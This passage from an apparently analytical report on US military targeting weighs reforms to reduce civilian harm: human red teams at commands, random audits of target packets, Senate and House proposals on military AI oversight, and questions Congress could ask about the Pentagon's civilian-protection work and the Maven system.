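In its 2022 plan, the Department of Defense requested 16 full-time posts, two at each of eight commands, for red teams that challenge a headquarters' thinking. In the longer term, it anticipated four posts at every combatant command and four more at each subordinate command responsible for joint fires. The Army was also to open a red-team school, but the plan did not give its cost.

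Those numbers are small for round-the-clock operations. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post continuously takes four people working 42 hours each, before allowing for leave or sickness. Two people could test the reasoning behind a campaign's main targets, but they could not be present for every strike.

Army Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021) reports that after the mistaken Kabul strike, the Air Force inspector general recommended placing people with strike teams to actively question their conclusions. He thought these red teams might help avoid errors in quick self-defence strikes. According to The Truth International, he also found that better communication with support staff might have raised more doubts but might not have prevented the attack. It is realistic to expect the same of a red team when everyone in the room fears another bombing.

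A red team has an advantage over a lawyer because nobody can tell its members that questioning the intelligence is not their job. The lawyer could learn from its objections and would no longer have to raise doubts alone.

US forces have not given the plan a full trial. DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. By the end of September, it had not fully completed any. Officials had proposed major changes in February, and parts of the department stopped or reversed their work without waiting for a decision. One combatant command had cut most of its civilian-harm staff by March 2025. Joint Staff and command officials told the inspectors that these cuts reduced readiness and increased the risk to US personnel and missions.

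Huntley favours the less demanding step of making the reduction of civilian harm an explicit objective in every operation. The staff build their work around the commander's objectives, so he expects them to take civilian harm more seriously if reducing it is one of those objectives. This might help an adviser in the furniture store case, because another drone pass would serve one of the commander's own aims. Huntley believes this would be the most effective reform, but he bases that on his experience and doesn't compare commands that have tried it with those that haven't.

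### Audits and questions from Congress

Regular audits would apply the sampling method from the 300 buildings to a whole command. If auditors fully rechecked 50 randomly chosen packets a month, including packets for targets nobody has struck, at four hours each, the work would take 200 hours, a little more than one full-time analyst works in a month. The results would give lawyers an estimate of how often each kind of packet is wrong, which they now lack. The auditors would need to be independent of the people who built the packets and to see more than the original summaries.

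The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would create a database of failures involving autonomous weapons and military AI, according to Just Security. The database could reveal patterns, but only among failures that somebody had noticed. The Senate version would also require training in questioning or overriding AI outputs. The House version would extend the Pentagon's autonomous-weapons policy to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calls this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

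Just Security argues that the Senate proposals leave open the important question of how much time, information and independence a human reviewer needs. Requiring human judgment does little to help a lawyer who receives 300 labels and must approve them by that evening.

Asking the questions that Hathaway and colleagues drew up for Congress in November 2026 would cost little compared with hiring new staff, though officials may have to answer some in secret. POGO's *Questions Congress Should Ask About Caribbean Boat Strikes* is a useful model because it groups its questions by phase of the targeting cycle. On legal review, lawmakers could ask what share of packets reach a lawyer with evidence past its age limit, and how often a lawyer's question leads the staff to withdraw a target. They could also ask whether Maven passes on warnings from the databases it draws on.

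Questions alone may not change much. Senators have demanded the findings on Minab but haven't received them. US law requires the Pentagon to operate its civilian-protection centre, yet the department cut most of the centre's staff. Congress would have more influence if it tied money for faster targeting software to answers about how often the targets are wrong.
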